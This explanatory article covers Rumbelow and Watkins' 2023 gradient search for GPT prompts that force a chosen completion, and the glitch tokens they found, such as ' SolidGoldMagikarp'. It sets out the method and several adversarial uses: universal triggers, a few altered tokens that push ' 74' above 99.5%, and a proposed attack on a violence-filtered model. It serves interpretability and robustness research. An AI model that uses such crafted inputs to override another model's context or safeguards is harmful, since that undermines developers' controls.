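# Rumbelow and Watkins' Optimised Prompts and the Discovery of Glitch Tokens

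## How did Rumbelow and Watkins search for prompts, and what did they find?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and the text a user gives it is the prompt. In prompt optimisation, a researcher chooses an output and a computer searches for an input that makes this output as probable as possible. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023) described such a search for GPT models, OpenAI's family of language models, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. During this work, they also found glitch tokens, short pieces of text such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" that GPT models could not repeat on request. The models responded with evasions, insults or unrelated words instead.

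Rumbelow works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. She and Watkins did the work over about two months at SERI-MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment research with experienced mentors. They published it on LessWrong, a forum where much writing on AI safety appears. The first post, from 5 February 2023, covers the prompt search and the strange tokens. The second, from 6 February, gives technical details, and the third, from 14 February, covers where the strange strings came from.

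### Tokens, embeddings and probabilities

Before a GPT model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which in GPT-2 and GPT-3 come from a fixed list of 50,257. Many tokens are whole words with the preceding space included, such as " girl". Others are fragments, such as "bsite" and "ysics". Each token has an index number (12485 for "bsite"), which is only a label, so tokens with neighbouring numbers need not have anything in common.

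The model uses the index to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers, so each token is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together in this space. Rumbelow and Watkins saw this when they grouped the embeddings with k-means clustering, and they said their prompt search would be impossible without this structure.

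After many layers of computation the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the logit. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities for the next token:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. To write a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

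### From images to text

Rumbelow and Watkins explain their method by comparison with feature visualisation, a technique for studying image classifiers, which score pictures for classes such as "goldfish" or "flamingo". The researcher starts from a random image, computes how the "goldfish" score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score. Repeating this many times produces an image with a very high "goldfish" score. This procedure is gradient descent (strictly ascent, because the aim is to raise the score).

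For VGG, a well-known image network, the image optimised for "goldfish" has scales and fins but doesn't depict any particular fish. It differs from every image in the training set, and it is useful because it shows which features the network associates with the class. If the optimised image showed only water, the network would have learned to recognise the places where goldfish are photographed, and it would label any picture of a pond as "goldfish". Whoever trained it would then know to get better data.

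This is harder to do with text. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but there is no token one per cent of the way from " cat" to " dog", so there is no gradient to follow. A blog post on the same problem, *can we backpropagate a prompt* (2024), uses the prompt "Here are two antonyms", followed by a word and "and", which should lead a model to supply the opposite word. The word "antonyms" is then blanked out, and the computer has to find something to fill the gap. The error in the output yields a gradient for the embedding in the gap, which the computer can use to adjust each of the embedding's numbers, but it yields no gradient for the token itself, because the lookup from index to embedding jumps from one row of a table to another.

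The search therefore has to move through embedding space. The 50,257 token embeddings fill hardly any of this 768-dimensional space, so almost every location in it corresponds to no token. An unconstrained search would settle at one of these in-between locations, which no user could type, so Rumbelow and Watkins added constraints to keep the search near real tokens.

### The search, step by step

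The authors released their code under the name "Backwards". When a reader asked for a sketch of the algorithm, Rumbelow gave one in a few sentences. With the standard parts filled in, it runs like this:

1. Choose a target token and a prompt length, and pick a starting embedding for each position in the prompt. Rumbelow started from cluster centroids (the average points of groups of related tokens) or from points close to the target.
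2. Feed these embeddings straight into the model, without the table lookup, and carry out one forward pass, meaning one run from input to output.
3. Read off the probability of the target as the next token and turn it into a loss, a number that is small when the probability is high.
4. Add a penalty that grows with the distance between each embedding and the nearest real token.
5. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to the prompt's embeddings and move them a small step downhill, keeping each at length 1. The model's own weights stay as they are.
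6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, then replace each embedding with the nearest real token and run the model on the prompt that results.

The post contains no formula for the loss. A general one of this type, which need not match the code in its details, is

L(e₁, …, eₙ) = −log p(t | e₁, …, eₙ) + λ Σᵢ minᵥ ‖eᵢ − Eᵥ‖²

where e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings under search, t is the target and Eᵥ is the embedding of token v. The first term is zero when the model is certain of the target and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The second is the sum of squared distances to the nearest tokens, and λ sets how much they count. (Rumbelow wrote of *maximising* the negative log probability, apparently a slip, since that would drive the target's probability down.)

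Rumbelow and Watkins rescaled the vectors in their prompt search to length 1. Rumbelow reported, without giving figures, that searching only among vectors of this length gave better results. Real GPT-2 embeddings vary in length, so a rescaled vector is not quite the one the model receives when somebody types the token, and a prompt has to be run with real tokens to establish whether it works. In a footnote, Rumbelow and Watkins had at first objected that OpenAI's website described its embeddings as having length 1, which was false of GPT-2. A reader explained that the statement concerned a separate product that turns whole passages into vectors.

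Rumbelow also thought the distance penalty was important, and said that someone else's apparently similar attempt seemed to have had no such penalty, which was probably why its results had not been meaningful.

### Why the last step can spoil the result

The crude replacement in step 6 cannot be avoided by calculating backwards from an embedding to its token. *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, a technical web page on related experiments, explains why. The lookup can be written as multiplying a vector of 50,257 entries, one for each token, by a matrix to give a vector of 768 numbers. Because the input has so many more entries than the output, infinitely many input vectors produce the same embedding, and the matrix has no inverse that could pick out the right one. Nearly all of those input vectors are blends of many tokens. Taking the nearest token is a simple alternative, but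 nearness in embedding space does not guarantee a similar effect on the output.

An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows what can go wrong. Take a prompt of a single token and a vocabulary with two candidates, " river" at (0.5, −0.5) and " stone" at (0.9, 0.5). Suppose that the loss on the target at a point (x, y) happens to be

0.1 + 10(x − 0.5)² + (y − 0.5)²

so that the output is sensitive to x and much less so to y. Leave out the penalty and the length restriction for now. The search starts at " river", where the gradient is (0, −2). With a step size of 0.25 it moves to (0.5, 0), and further steps bring it towards the lowest point at (0.5, 0.5).

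| Point | Position | Loss | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| " river", the start | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.10 | 33% |
| After one step | (0.5, 0) | 0.35 | 70% |
| Lowest point, no token there | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 90% |
| " stone", the token nearest to the lowest point | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.70 | 18% |

The token " stone" is 0.4 away from the lowest point and " river" is 1.0 away, so " stone" becomes the replacement. The probability drops from 90% to 18%, which is lower than at the start of the search.

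With the penalty added at λ = 1, the first step from " river" again leads to (0.5, 0). The pull towards the lowest point and the pull back to " river" cancel exactly there, so the search stops. The nearest token is " river", with its 33%. The penalty prevents the bad swap, but the search also ends at the token it started from. A search that started near " stone" would have ended at " stone" for the same reason. The problem is worse in a real prompt, because the best token for one position depends on the tokens in all the others. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting points and on λ.

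### Targets of several tokens

Generating n tokens normally takes n forward passes, because each new token is added to the input for the next pass. A reader of the post suggested that the search could replace these with a single pass. A GPT model predicts the next token at every position of its input, so one pass over the prompt followed by the target output gives the probability of each target token given all the tokens before it. The reader proposed maximising the product of these probabilities, which is the probability of the whole target output.

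Rumbelow replied that the code could already handle such targets. It used n forward passes to generate an output of n tokens and optimised the mean probability of the target tokens at each position, but took "way longer" to find good solutions. If Rumbelow meant the plain average, the search could favour a prompt that gets most of the target right but almost never produces all of it. For example, if three target tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the mean is 0.60, but the chance of getting all three is only 0.8%.

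### The optimised prompts and what they can show

The post shows the prompts as images, with each target completion in bold. One group has " girl" as its target. Rumbelow and Watkins do not discuss these prompts individually. They leave readers to "lament the state of the internet", so they evidently found the results unpleasant and attributed them to the model's web training text.

That reading is plausible. If a handful of tokens makes " girl" very probable, the model connects those tokens with the word, and it almost certainly learned the connection from its training text. Such a prompt is the counterpart of the picture of a goldfish with scales and fins, and it could expose a bad association as a picture of plain water would.

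An optimised prompt is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The search looks for the input with the most extreme effect, and Rumbelow and Watkins say they were not optimising for realistic inputs. Many different prompts can lead to the same output, so a single prompt is little evidence of which associations are strongest. The prompt may also reflect where the search began. If a search starts close to the embedding of " girl", and a penalty keeps it near the surrounding tokens, some related words will appear in the prompt simply because the search started among them. Runs from random starting points, or from words unconnected to the target, would help separate the model's influence from that of the starting point.

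Rumbelow and Watkins listed three uses for the method: drawing out what a model knows, generating adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model misbehave), and automating the search for good prompts. One reader proposed generating adversarial inputs for a model that Redwood Research had trained to avoid violent text, and thought that prompts resembling what users really type would be more valuable than bizarre ones. Another pointed out that a language model can estimate how probable a text is, and that a developer might use this to detect and reject strings of unrelated tokens. Typical image classifiers can't check their inputs this way.

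### How far the claims hold

Rumbelow and Watkins call their method "model-agnostic". It does not depend on the particular design of GPT-2 and should work on any language model that turns tokens into embeddings and allows gradients to be computed. But computing gradients requires the model's weights. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2 but offered GPT-3 only through an interface that returned text and some probabilities, so outsiders could not run the search on GPT-3.

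They also write that the method "reliably" finds prompts for a target completion. The post gives no success rate, so readers can't tell how many targets they tried, how often the final prompt failed after the replacement with real tokens, or whether a simpler search would have done as well. They do caution that the method is a prototype and the post a work in progress. The examples show that the search can work, but a success rate is needed to show that it works reliably.

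The general idea was less new than the post suggests. A commenter said that *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, a 2019 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues, had done the same thing, and Rumbelow replied that they had not known of it. Wallace and colleagues also used gradients to find token sequences that push a model, GPT-2 included, towards a chosen kind of output. They looked for short sequences that would work when attached to many different inputs. Their search moved from one real token to another, using the gradient to estimate which token to swap in next. The commenter was right about the general idea, but Rumbelow and Watkins searched through embedding space in a different way. A second commenter, after skimming the paper, found nothing in it resembling the strange tokens.

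In the most informative test, another reader adapted the search to change only a small share of the tokens in an existing text, then measured how few changes would force a chosen output. A few changes to a paragraph about COVID were enough to make the model give " 74" a probability of more than 99.5% as the next token. So the method does not need a prompt made up wholly of odd tokens, and a few changed tokens can override a long, coherent context.

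The search had put the target itself into the altered text, which included the words "infected Majesty the virus will experience mild to moderate 74". Language models readily repeat what has already appeared in their input, so part of the effect may be copying, which would reveal little about what the model associates with the number. When the reader set " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the target, the search could obtain that token only by inserting it in the text.

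## How did this work lead to " SolidGoldMagikarp", and what did the tokens do?

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the glitch tokens while studying clusters they had found in the embedding space that the prompt search moves through. The optimised prompts themselves did not reveal the tokens.

### The token nearest the centre

The k-means algorithm starts with k randomly placed centres. It assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Many of the resulting clusters of related tokens were much the same across different random starts.

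To check what a cluster was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token closest to its centre. They kept getting strings that had nothing to do with the cluster, even where the answer should have been predictable, such as a first name for a cluster of first names. Some were control characters, the invisible codes that computers use to format text. Others were long run-together names such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". The same few tokens came up each time they repeated the clustering. Oddly, these tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were closest to, and many of them were grouped together in a few other clusters.

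Many of these tokens lie close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, which is the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed this after first guessing, wrongly, that these were the tokens with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest vectors. A token near the centroid can still have a large norm, because the embeddings need not be centred on zero. If the centroid were at (3, 0), a token at (3, 0.1) would be only 0.1 away from it but have a norm of about 3. A token at (1, 0) would have a norm of only 1 but be 2 away from the centroid.

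Closeness to the overall centroid also accounts for the odd cluster membership. Write m for the overall centroid, c for the centre of one cluster and x for the tokens in that cluster. Then

mean ‖x − m‖² = ‖c − m‖² + mean ‖x − c‖²

Suppose the left-hand side is 1 and the cluster's centre lies 0.5 from the overall centroid. The members' typical distance from their own centre is then √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87. A token at the overall centroid is only 0.5 away, so it is closer to the cluster's centre than a typical member is. It can therefore be the closest token to dozens of cluster centres, although k-means assigns it to just one cluster. Some members of a large cluster would probably lie near its centre in two dimensions, but in 768 dimensions tokens can differ from their cluster's average in so many ways at once that hardly any need to be close to it.

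Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) remarked in their technical follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, that the strange tokens seemed closer to everything than anything else was. A reader recognised this as hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional data where a few points are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others.

### Distances in three models

Rumbelow and Watkins measured distances from the centroid in three models with public weights. GPT2-small and GPT2-xl are the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2. GPT-J, a bigger model from the research collective EleutherAI, uses the GPT-2 vocabulary.

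| Model | Mean distance of all tokens | Example of a glitch token | Its distance | Its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.003 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.063 | fifth nearest |
| GPT2-small | 3.391 | " externalToEVA" | 1.531 | nearest |
| GPT2-xl | 1.838 | "rawdownload" | 3.340 | farthest |

The three spaces have different scales, so a distance is meaningful only relative to the mean for the same model. The pattern is very clear in GPT-J, where the 50 tokens nearest the centroid all lie within 0.145 of it and most are strange strings or unprintable bytes. In GPT2-small, even the nearest tokens lie at 45% of the mean distance from the centroid. That model's twenty farthest tokens also include "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy", all of which are on Rumbelow and Watkins' published list of glitch tokens.

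GPT2-xl reverses the pattern. The tokens nearest its centroid are everyday ones such as " It", " That" and "'re", while the strange strings crowd the far end. So closeness to the centroid led the authors to the tokens, but it can't serve as a general test for them. (They suspected that the models' embeddings had started training from different places.)

Rumbelow and Watkins also could not measure GPT-3, because its weights were not public. They found the tokens in one set of models and saw the most bizarre behaviour in another, and only a shared vocabulary connected the two.

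### Asking the models to repeat the tokens

A Google search for some of the strings turned up nothing substantial, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182" and " guiActiveUn" into " reception". These substitutions were consistent over many attempts at the time, but they did not last. " Smartstocks" first came back as "Followers" and a couple of weeks later as "406". After that, ChatGPT wrote an opening quotation mark and stopped, as it usually did for most of the strange tokens.

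ChatGPT was poorly suited to testing the tokens because users could not set its temperature and OpenAI was changing it from day to day (by 14 February, OpenAI appeared to have patched the fault). Rumbelow and Watkins therefore switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and ran it at temperature 0. They wrote twelve templates, all close variants of "Please can you repeat back the string '…' to me?", which differed in word order, politeness and the use of single or double quotation marks. These small changes often produced entirely different answers, and some prompts gave different answers on different runs even at temperature 0.

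Many answers were evasions, such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." Others substituted a different word, so that " DevOnline" became "dog" and "InstoreAndOnline" became "Institute" or "Instruction". The model answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", though repeating the same prompt often produced an evasion instead. Sometimes it spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter, answering " strutConnector" with "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L". For " petertodd" it once spelled out a sentence saying that nothing is fair in this world of madness.

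The model also answered some glitch tokens with other glitch tokens. When asked for "EStreamFrame", it gave "SpaceEngineers", and when asked for the Japanese token "龍喚士", it gave " Dragonbound". When asked for " Dragonbound", it gave only the word "Deity" under all twelve templates. Rumbelow and Watkins saw such consistency for only one other token, the very long "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", which the model cut short in a predictable way.

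Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of the completions contained " newcom", as in "The string ' newcom' is not a word." The estimate covers many thousands of completions, with frequent repeats, from 133 tokens and twelve templates. " newcom" is an ordinary token, presumably from "newcomer", that GPT models can repeat without trouble. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, though much less often. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of this tendency.

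There are no comparable estimates for the other kinds of answer. The first post gives a selection of memorable examples, which show that the model could respond with an insult when asked to repeat a token, but not how often it did. The frequency probably also depends on the model, since one commenter had found davinci-instruct-beta much more prone to extreme and emotional answers to these tokens than any other model.

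### Was the token to blame, or just an odd string?

A person might also have trouble repeating "cloneembedreportprint", so Rumbelow and Watkins used GPT-2 and GPT-J to compare the failures with those on other unfamiliar strings. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so their failure to obey "Please repeat" would have meant little. Instead, each prompt contained three examples of a string followed by an arrow and the same string again, then a fourth string and an arrow. A model that picks up the pattern should copy the fourth string.

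| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21% copied | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The random letters and digits in the last column are at least as unfamiliar as "cloneembedreportprint", yet the models copied them almost as well as English words, or better. The tokenizer splits a random string into several common pieces, which a model can copy one after another, but it passes a glitch token to the model as a single piece. This suggests that the failures to copy glitch tokens come from the tokens themselves rather than from how odd the strings look.

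GPT2-xl, the one model whose glitch tokens lie far from the centroid, did much better than the other two. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid might make a token harder to repeat. This is only a possibility, because there are just three models and they differ in size and training. Given the 51%, "unspeakable", their word for these tokens, is too strong as a general description.

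A commenter ran a neater test by asking ChatGPT to repeat invented words ending in "ertodd", which is itself a glitch token. ChatGPT repeated " repeatertodd" and " four-seatertodd" correctly but reduced " aertodd" to "a" and " qwertyertodd" to "qwerty". It lost the ending only when the tokenizer kept "ertodd" as one token, as in " aertodd", which becomes " a" and "ertodd". The tokenizer splits " repeatertodd" into " repe", "ater", "t" and "odd", which are all harmless.

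The same thing explains why the fault could depend on quotation marks. Without them, the word "rawdownload" in the middle of a sentence follows a space, and the tokenizer splits it into " raw" and "download". With a quotation mark directly in front, there is no space, and the model receives the single token "rawdownload". ChatGPT repeated the word correctly when one user left it unquoted, but answered "LL" when the user put it in quotation marks.

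### Screening the whole vocabulary

The clusters had revealed only some of the glitch tokens. To find the rest, Rumbelow and Watkins used a "Please repeat" prompt to test davinci-instruct-beta on each of the 50,257 tokens at temperature 0. A program compared the answers with the tokens, ignoring capitalization and quotation marks. The model had repeated the great majority correctly, leaving a few thousand possible glitch tokens.

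Rumbelow and Watkins then grouped the suspect tokens into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as possible. This ruled out all but 374 tokens, or 0.7% of the vocabulary.

The procedure had been mostly mechanical up to this point, but Rumbelow and Watkins then used their judgement to sort the 374 tokens into 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" ones. Many of the "merely confused" tokens are fragments that hardly ever occur alone. ChatGPT completed "bsite" to "website", "ignty" to "sovereignty" and "ysics" to "physics". It could easily produce such a fragment within a word but tended not to produce it alone. The "truly weird" tokens made ChatGPT stop or substitute something unrelated, or led davinci-instruct-beta to give an insulting, sinister or bizarre answer. Rumbelow and Watkins had no rule for how bizarre an answer had to be, and they called their working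 definition "somewhat fuzzy" and the search "somewhat ad hoc".

The published list soon grew from 133 tokens to 141. Two of the eight additions, " Leilan" and "aterasu", had been on the "merely confused" list. The other six, including "uyomi" and " TAMADRA", were on neither list, so the screening had missed them. The screening dropped a token as soon as it passed either test, so it could easily miss tokens that failed only under certain wordings.

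The list may also include tokens that do not belong. One reader objected to "天", a very common Chinese character meaning "sky" or "heaven", which ChatGPT repeated and defined correctly. Another reader entered each listed token that does not begin with a space five times on OpenAI's GPT-3 test page, without quotation marks and at temperature 0.7. Most results were normal or understandable, and the reader classed only four tokens as truly anomalous. One of the authors replied that many more would be anomalous in davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. Both can be right, because whether a token counts as a glitch token depends partly on the model and the prompt.

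### Earlier sightings

Others had noticed these tokens before February 2023. In December 2021 a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, wrote up an exploration of GPT2-small's embeddings that later appeared on LessWrong. The researcher had tried removing all of the model's layers, so that the embedding of the input token goes straight to the scoring of the next token. The score for token v after token u is then the dot product of their embeddings,

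e_u · e_v = ‖e_u‖ ‖e_v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Almost every token gave itself the highest score. The exceptions were tokens with a longer vector in nearly the same direction. If u has length 1 and v has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, then u scores 1 with itself but 1.35 with v.

Many of these exceptions, including "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", looked like text written for machines. When GPT-3 received that token as a prompt, it continued with coherent product data like that on a bridal shop's web pages. The researcher also found a group of odd tokens crowded together in one spot, and guessed that the spot was "a sort of wastebasket" for tokens the model had no use for, but had not tested whether models could repeat them.

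People were also discussing the failure to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" before the first post. In a Twitter thread from around 2 February 2023, one message named it as a favourite token and credited the user @nabla_theta, and another proposed getting GPT-3 to repeat it as a "fun exercise". According to a message of 2 February, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 very reliably answered "distribute", while text-davinci-002 answered "disperse", so the answers could help identify which base model an instruction-following model came from. A short LessWrong post from about the same time showed ChatGPT reading the token as "distribute" and credited a tweet by the pseudonymous researcher janus.

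Rumbelow and Watkins date their work to January 2023, so it is hard to tell who discovered the fault first. They called it "previously undocumented", which is fair if it means nobody had published a systematic account. They mainly added a search through the whole vocabulary and a record of the range of behaviour they saw.

### Reception

The first post became one of the most popular in LessWrong's history. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), an index page on the subject, lists it with 679 points and 206 comments, compared with 91 points and 35 comments for the third post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk researcher who founded the forum, had not examined the work in detail but praised its approach of looking for ways a system breaks and using technical tools to find anomalies inside the model that matched anomalies in its behaviour. He wrote that people who produce interesting new kinds of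 AI breakages "should be cherished and cultivated".

Some readers could not see why the post attracted so much attention. One considered the phenomenon "just some oddity of the tokenization process". Another suspected hubness, which a colleague had said appears in many fields. In music retrieval, for example, one Joni Mitchell album had turned up confusingly often in search results. Hubness can explain why the same tokens were closest to so many cluster centres, but not why a model asked to repeat one of them would answer "You're a jerk". The tokenization objection is stronger, though a reply to it argued that Yudkowsky had been praising the habit of looking for such faults more than this particular find.

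News of the tokens also spread beyond the forum. *ChatGPT goes wild! Is “SolidGoldMagikarp” the new “42”?*, a blog post from 9 February 2023, picked up the token from Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Alexander wrote that the strange tokens were at "the very center of GPT's embedding space". This is accurate for GPT-J, but Rumbelow and Watkins found the opposite in GPT2-xl, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it for ChatGPT.

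## Why do these tokens confuse the models?

These tokens most likely confuse the models because the models had almost no training on them. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from one body of text, and the model may learn from another, or from a cleaned version of the same one. If a string is frequent in the first text and missing from the second, it gets a token that the model never learns to use. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this in their first post as a "possible, partial explanation", and it has since become the standard one. Land and Bartolo include it in their definition of a glitch token in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024).

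### Where the strings came from

SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks, Adinida and davidjl123 (whose token, " davidjl", lacks the digits) are Reddit users. All six were prolific members of r/counting, a forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. A leaderboard ranks the most active members, who have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of these comments. A reader of the first post found all six names in the code of a program that updates the leaderboard. Names attached to so many comments would be frequent in raw Reddit data, and it would be natural to filter out comments that contain only a number before training. OpenAI has not said whether it did this.

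ChatGPT's answers of "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and "406" for " Smartstocks" fit this origin. They also suggest that the model was trained on a little of the counting material, since a token with no training would have no particular connection with numbers.

In their third post, Rumbelow and Watkins traced most of the other strings by looking for them online. They attributed ten to Kerbal Space Program, a game about building rockets. Two of these, " srfN" and " sqor", appear in a saved game uploaded with a bug report. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity" seem to come from the code behind a web shop's page for a dress. Another group comes from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. The group includes " Leilan", " Mechdragon", and the fragments "uyomi" and "aterasu", from the names of the gods Tsukuyomi and Amaterasu. The Japanese for "thirty-one" is probably from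 this game too, which once had a dungeon advertising the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins and its 31 flavours. Rumbelow and Watkins found no source for "?????-?????-".

The game may also explain why GPT-3 answered "龍喚士" with " Dragonbound". The Japanese term means "dragon caller", and the game's American website often uses "Dragon Caller" and "Dragonbound" together.

### How byte-pair encoding leaves fragments behind

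GPT-2's vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts with 256 single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. It makes 50,000 merges and numbers the new tokens in the order it creates them.

Suppose that, late in this process, the text contains " The" followed by "Nitrome" 1,000 times, and that "Fan" comes next in 990 of these cases. If no other pair is more frequent, the two pieces merge into " TheNitrome", token 42089. The program then counts the pairs again. If " TheNitrome" and "Fan" are now the most frequent pair, they merge into " TheNitromeFan", token 42090. That leaves only ten uses of " TheNitrome" on its own, but the procedure never deletes a token, so the fragment stays in the vocabulary.

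The counts are invented, but the index numbers are real. This late in the process, many pairs have nearly equal counts, so two consecutive merges of this kind mean that "Fan" almost always followed " TheNitrome". "Nitrome" has a slightly lower number, 42066, probably because it is also the name of a game developer and therefore appeared in other contexts. The shop tokens "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbered 40240, 40241 and 40242, which suggests that the first two are left over from building the third.

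A token left over from an intermediate merge is rare even in the text used to build the tokenizer, so it can become a glitch token even if the model was trained on similar text. *LiteToken* (2026) documents such leftovers in commonly used tokenizers and reports that trained models can often work without them, with no further training. Leftovers don't explain why " TheNitromeFan" is rare, though, because that token is the end product of its merges.

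### Were the strings really missing from the training text?

A 2024 LessWrong post on byte-pair fragments expresses doubt that most glitch tokens were excluded from training. It reports a search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, that found 13 uses of the token " practition", mostly in misspellings or words broken across lines. The token hardly ever appears in correctly spelled text because " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, so it would be rare even if nothing had been removed from the training data.

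The same author found 9,468 uses of a token made up of 64 alternating "Ã" and "Â" characters, a kind of junk text produced by faulty encoding. All of them came from archive.org, where one page of this text was 200,000 characters long. Several shorter tokens of the same kind are on Rumbelow and Watkins' list. Even if these tokens are common, a model may learn very little from them, because they are mostly surrounded by more of the same.

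There is also no record that the tokenizer was trained on a separate text. One reader pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 describes a single dataset, and that people had always assumed the vocabulary came from it. But another commenter counted 99 GPT-2 tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, and wrote that " TheNitromeFan" is also missing from it. A string must have been frequent in some text to become a token. However, OpenWebText is only a reconstruction of OpenAI's dataset, and the original may have contained the missing strings.

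This dispute matters less for GPT-3 and GPT-J. Both reused GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on different text, so some mismatch was certain. The strangest behaviour also came from GPT-3. Exclusion, leftover fragments and repetitive junk can all produce under-trained tokens, and the list probably contains some of each.

### What happens to a token without training

An interpretability researcher explained the consequences in a long comment on the first post. A GPT model needs a vector for each token in two places. At the input it uses the embedding E_v. At the output it uses the unembedding U_v, and the logit is the dot product of U_v with the model's final internal vector h:

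z_v = h · U_v

During training, the loss is −log p(t), where t is the token that really comes next. Its gradient with respect to U_v is

(p_v − 1) h  if v is the correct token, and  p_v h  if it is not.

Gradient descent moves U_v in the opposite direction. Each time v is the wrong answer, U_v moves a little away from h, which lowers the token's score in similar contexts. For an ordinary token, U_v moves back towards h whenever v is the right answer. A token that never occurs is always the wrong answer, so its score only goes down. Its embedding E_v has a gradient of exactly zero, because E_v enters the computation only when the token is in the input.

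The effect on the model depends on whether it has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output scores. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, but GPT-J doesn't. The researcher said GPT-3 doesn't either, citing someone who had worked on it.

| | Separate matrices (GPT-J, reportedly GPT-3) | One shared matrix (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the output | Moves towards a very low score | Moves towards a very low score |
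| Vector at the input | Stays at its random starting values | Is the same vector as at the output |
| What the model receives when a user types the token | Random numbers | Numbers suited only to keeping the token out of the output |

Either way, the later layers get a vector they have never processed. McCormick (2025) notes that GPT-2 has a built-in bias for or against every token, whatever the input, and that rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" have the most negative bias. The output half of the argument predicts this negative bias.

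In a more recent case, a token failed only as output. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, investigated why models in its M2 series could answer questions about the singer Ma Jiaqi but often could not write "嘉祺" (Jiaqi), which is a single token. The model could produce the token after its first, general stage of training, but the data for the next stage, which taught it to hold conversations, contained the token in fewer than five samples. During that stage the token's input embedding hardly changed, so the model could still understand the name. The token's output vector changed more than almost any other in the vocabulary, which is why the model often failed to write it.

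MiniMax then repeated this stage with about 500 added conversations in which the model had to copy shuffled lists of tokens, so that each of the 200,064 tokens appeared at least 20 times. In the original run, 9,805 output vectors had changed direction enough that their cosine similarity to their earlier values was below 0.95. With the added data, none changed that much, and the model could write the name. Because MiniMax changed the training data and compared the results, this is better evidence about the cause than anything available for GPT-3. However, "嘉祺" had been well trained at first, and the GPT-3 tokens probably never were.

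### Does the shared matrix explain the clusters?

The researcher suspected that the clustering results were an artefact of GPT-2's shared matrix. Testing this required a model with the same vocabulary but separate matrices, and another reader pointed out that GPT-J was one. GPT-J's glitch tokens cluster around the centroid more tightly than those of either GPT-2 model, so the shared matrix cannot be the whole cause.

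The rest of the researcher's account fits GPT-J well. If untrained embeddings stay at their random starting values, they should all have nearly the same length. Each GPT-J embedding has 4,096 numbers. If these are random with standard deviation s, the embedding's length is about s√4096 = 64s, and typically varies by about 1%. The 19 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins list as nearest to GPT-J's centroid are all between 0.0618 and 0.0635 away from it. Untrained random vectors with s close to 0.001 would be about this far from the centroid if the centroid is near zero.

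One could easily test this further using GPT-J's 143 dummy tokens, which were added to bring its vocabulary to a convenient size and certainly had no training. Rumbelow and Watkins removed them from their lists. If the dummy tokens lie at the same distance as " SolidGoldMagikarp", that token was probably untrained in GPT-J too.

In GPT-2, the tokens should end up together for a different reason, since they all move away from much the same internal vectors. The distances are consistent with this. The tokens nearest to GPT2-small's centroid are all between 1.530 and 1.537 from it, and the 20 farthest from GPT2-xl's centroid are between 3.32 and 3.34 away. The 20 farthest in GPT2-small, a more mixed group, range from 4.98 to 5.57. This reasoning implies that untrained tokens gather in one place, but that place could be near the centroid or far from it. GPT2-xl could differ because it had different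 starting values, as Rumbelow and Watkins suspected, but they had not checked its training history.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had suggested a similar idea, that the tokens nearest the centroid were those that had moved least in training. One of the authors had rejected it because glitch tokens occur at all distances from the centroid, and " gmaxwell" is at an almost average distance in GPT2-small. This is only a weak objection to under-training, because a token that appears a few times in training can move away from its starting point and still be badly learned.

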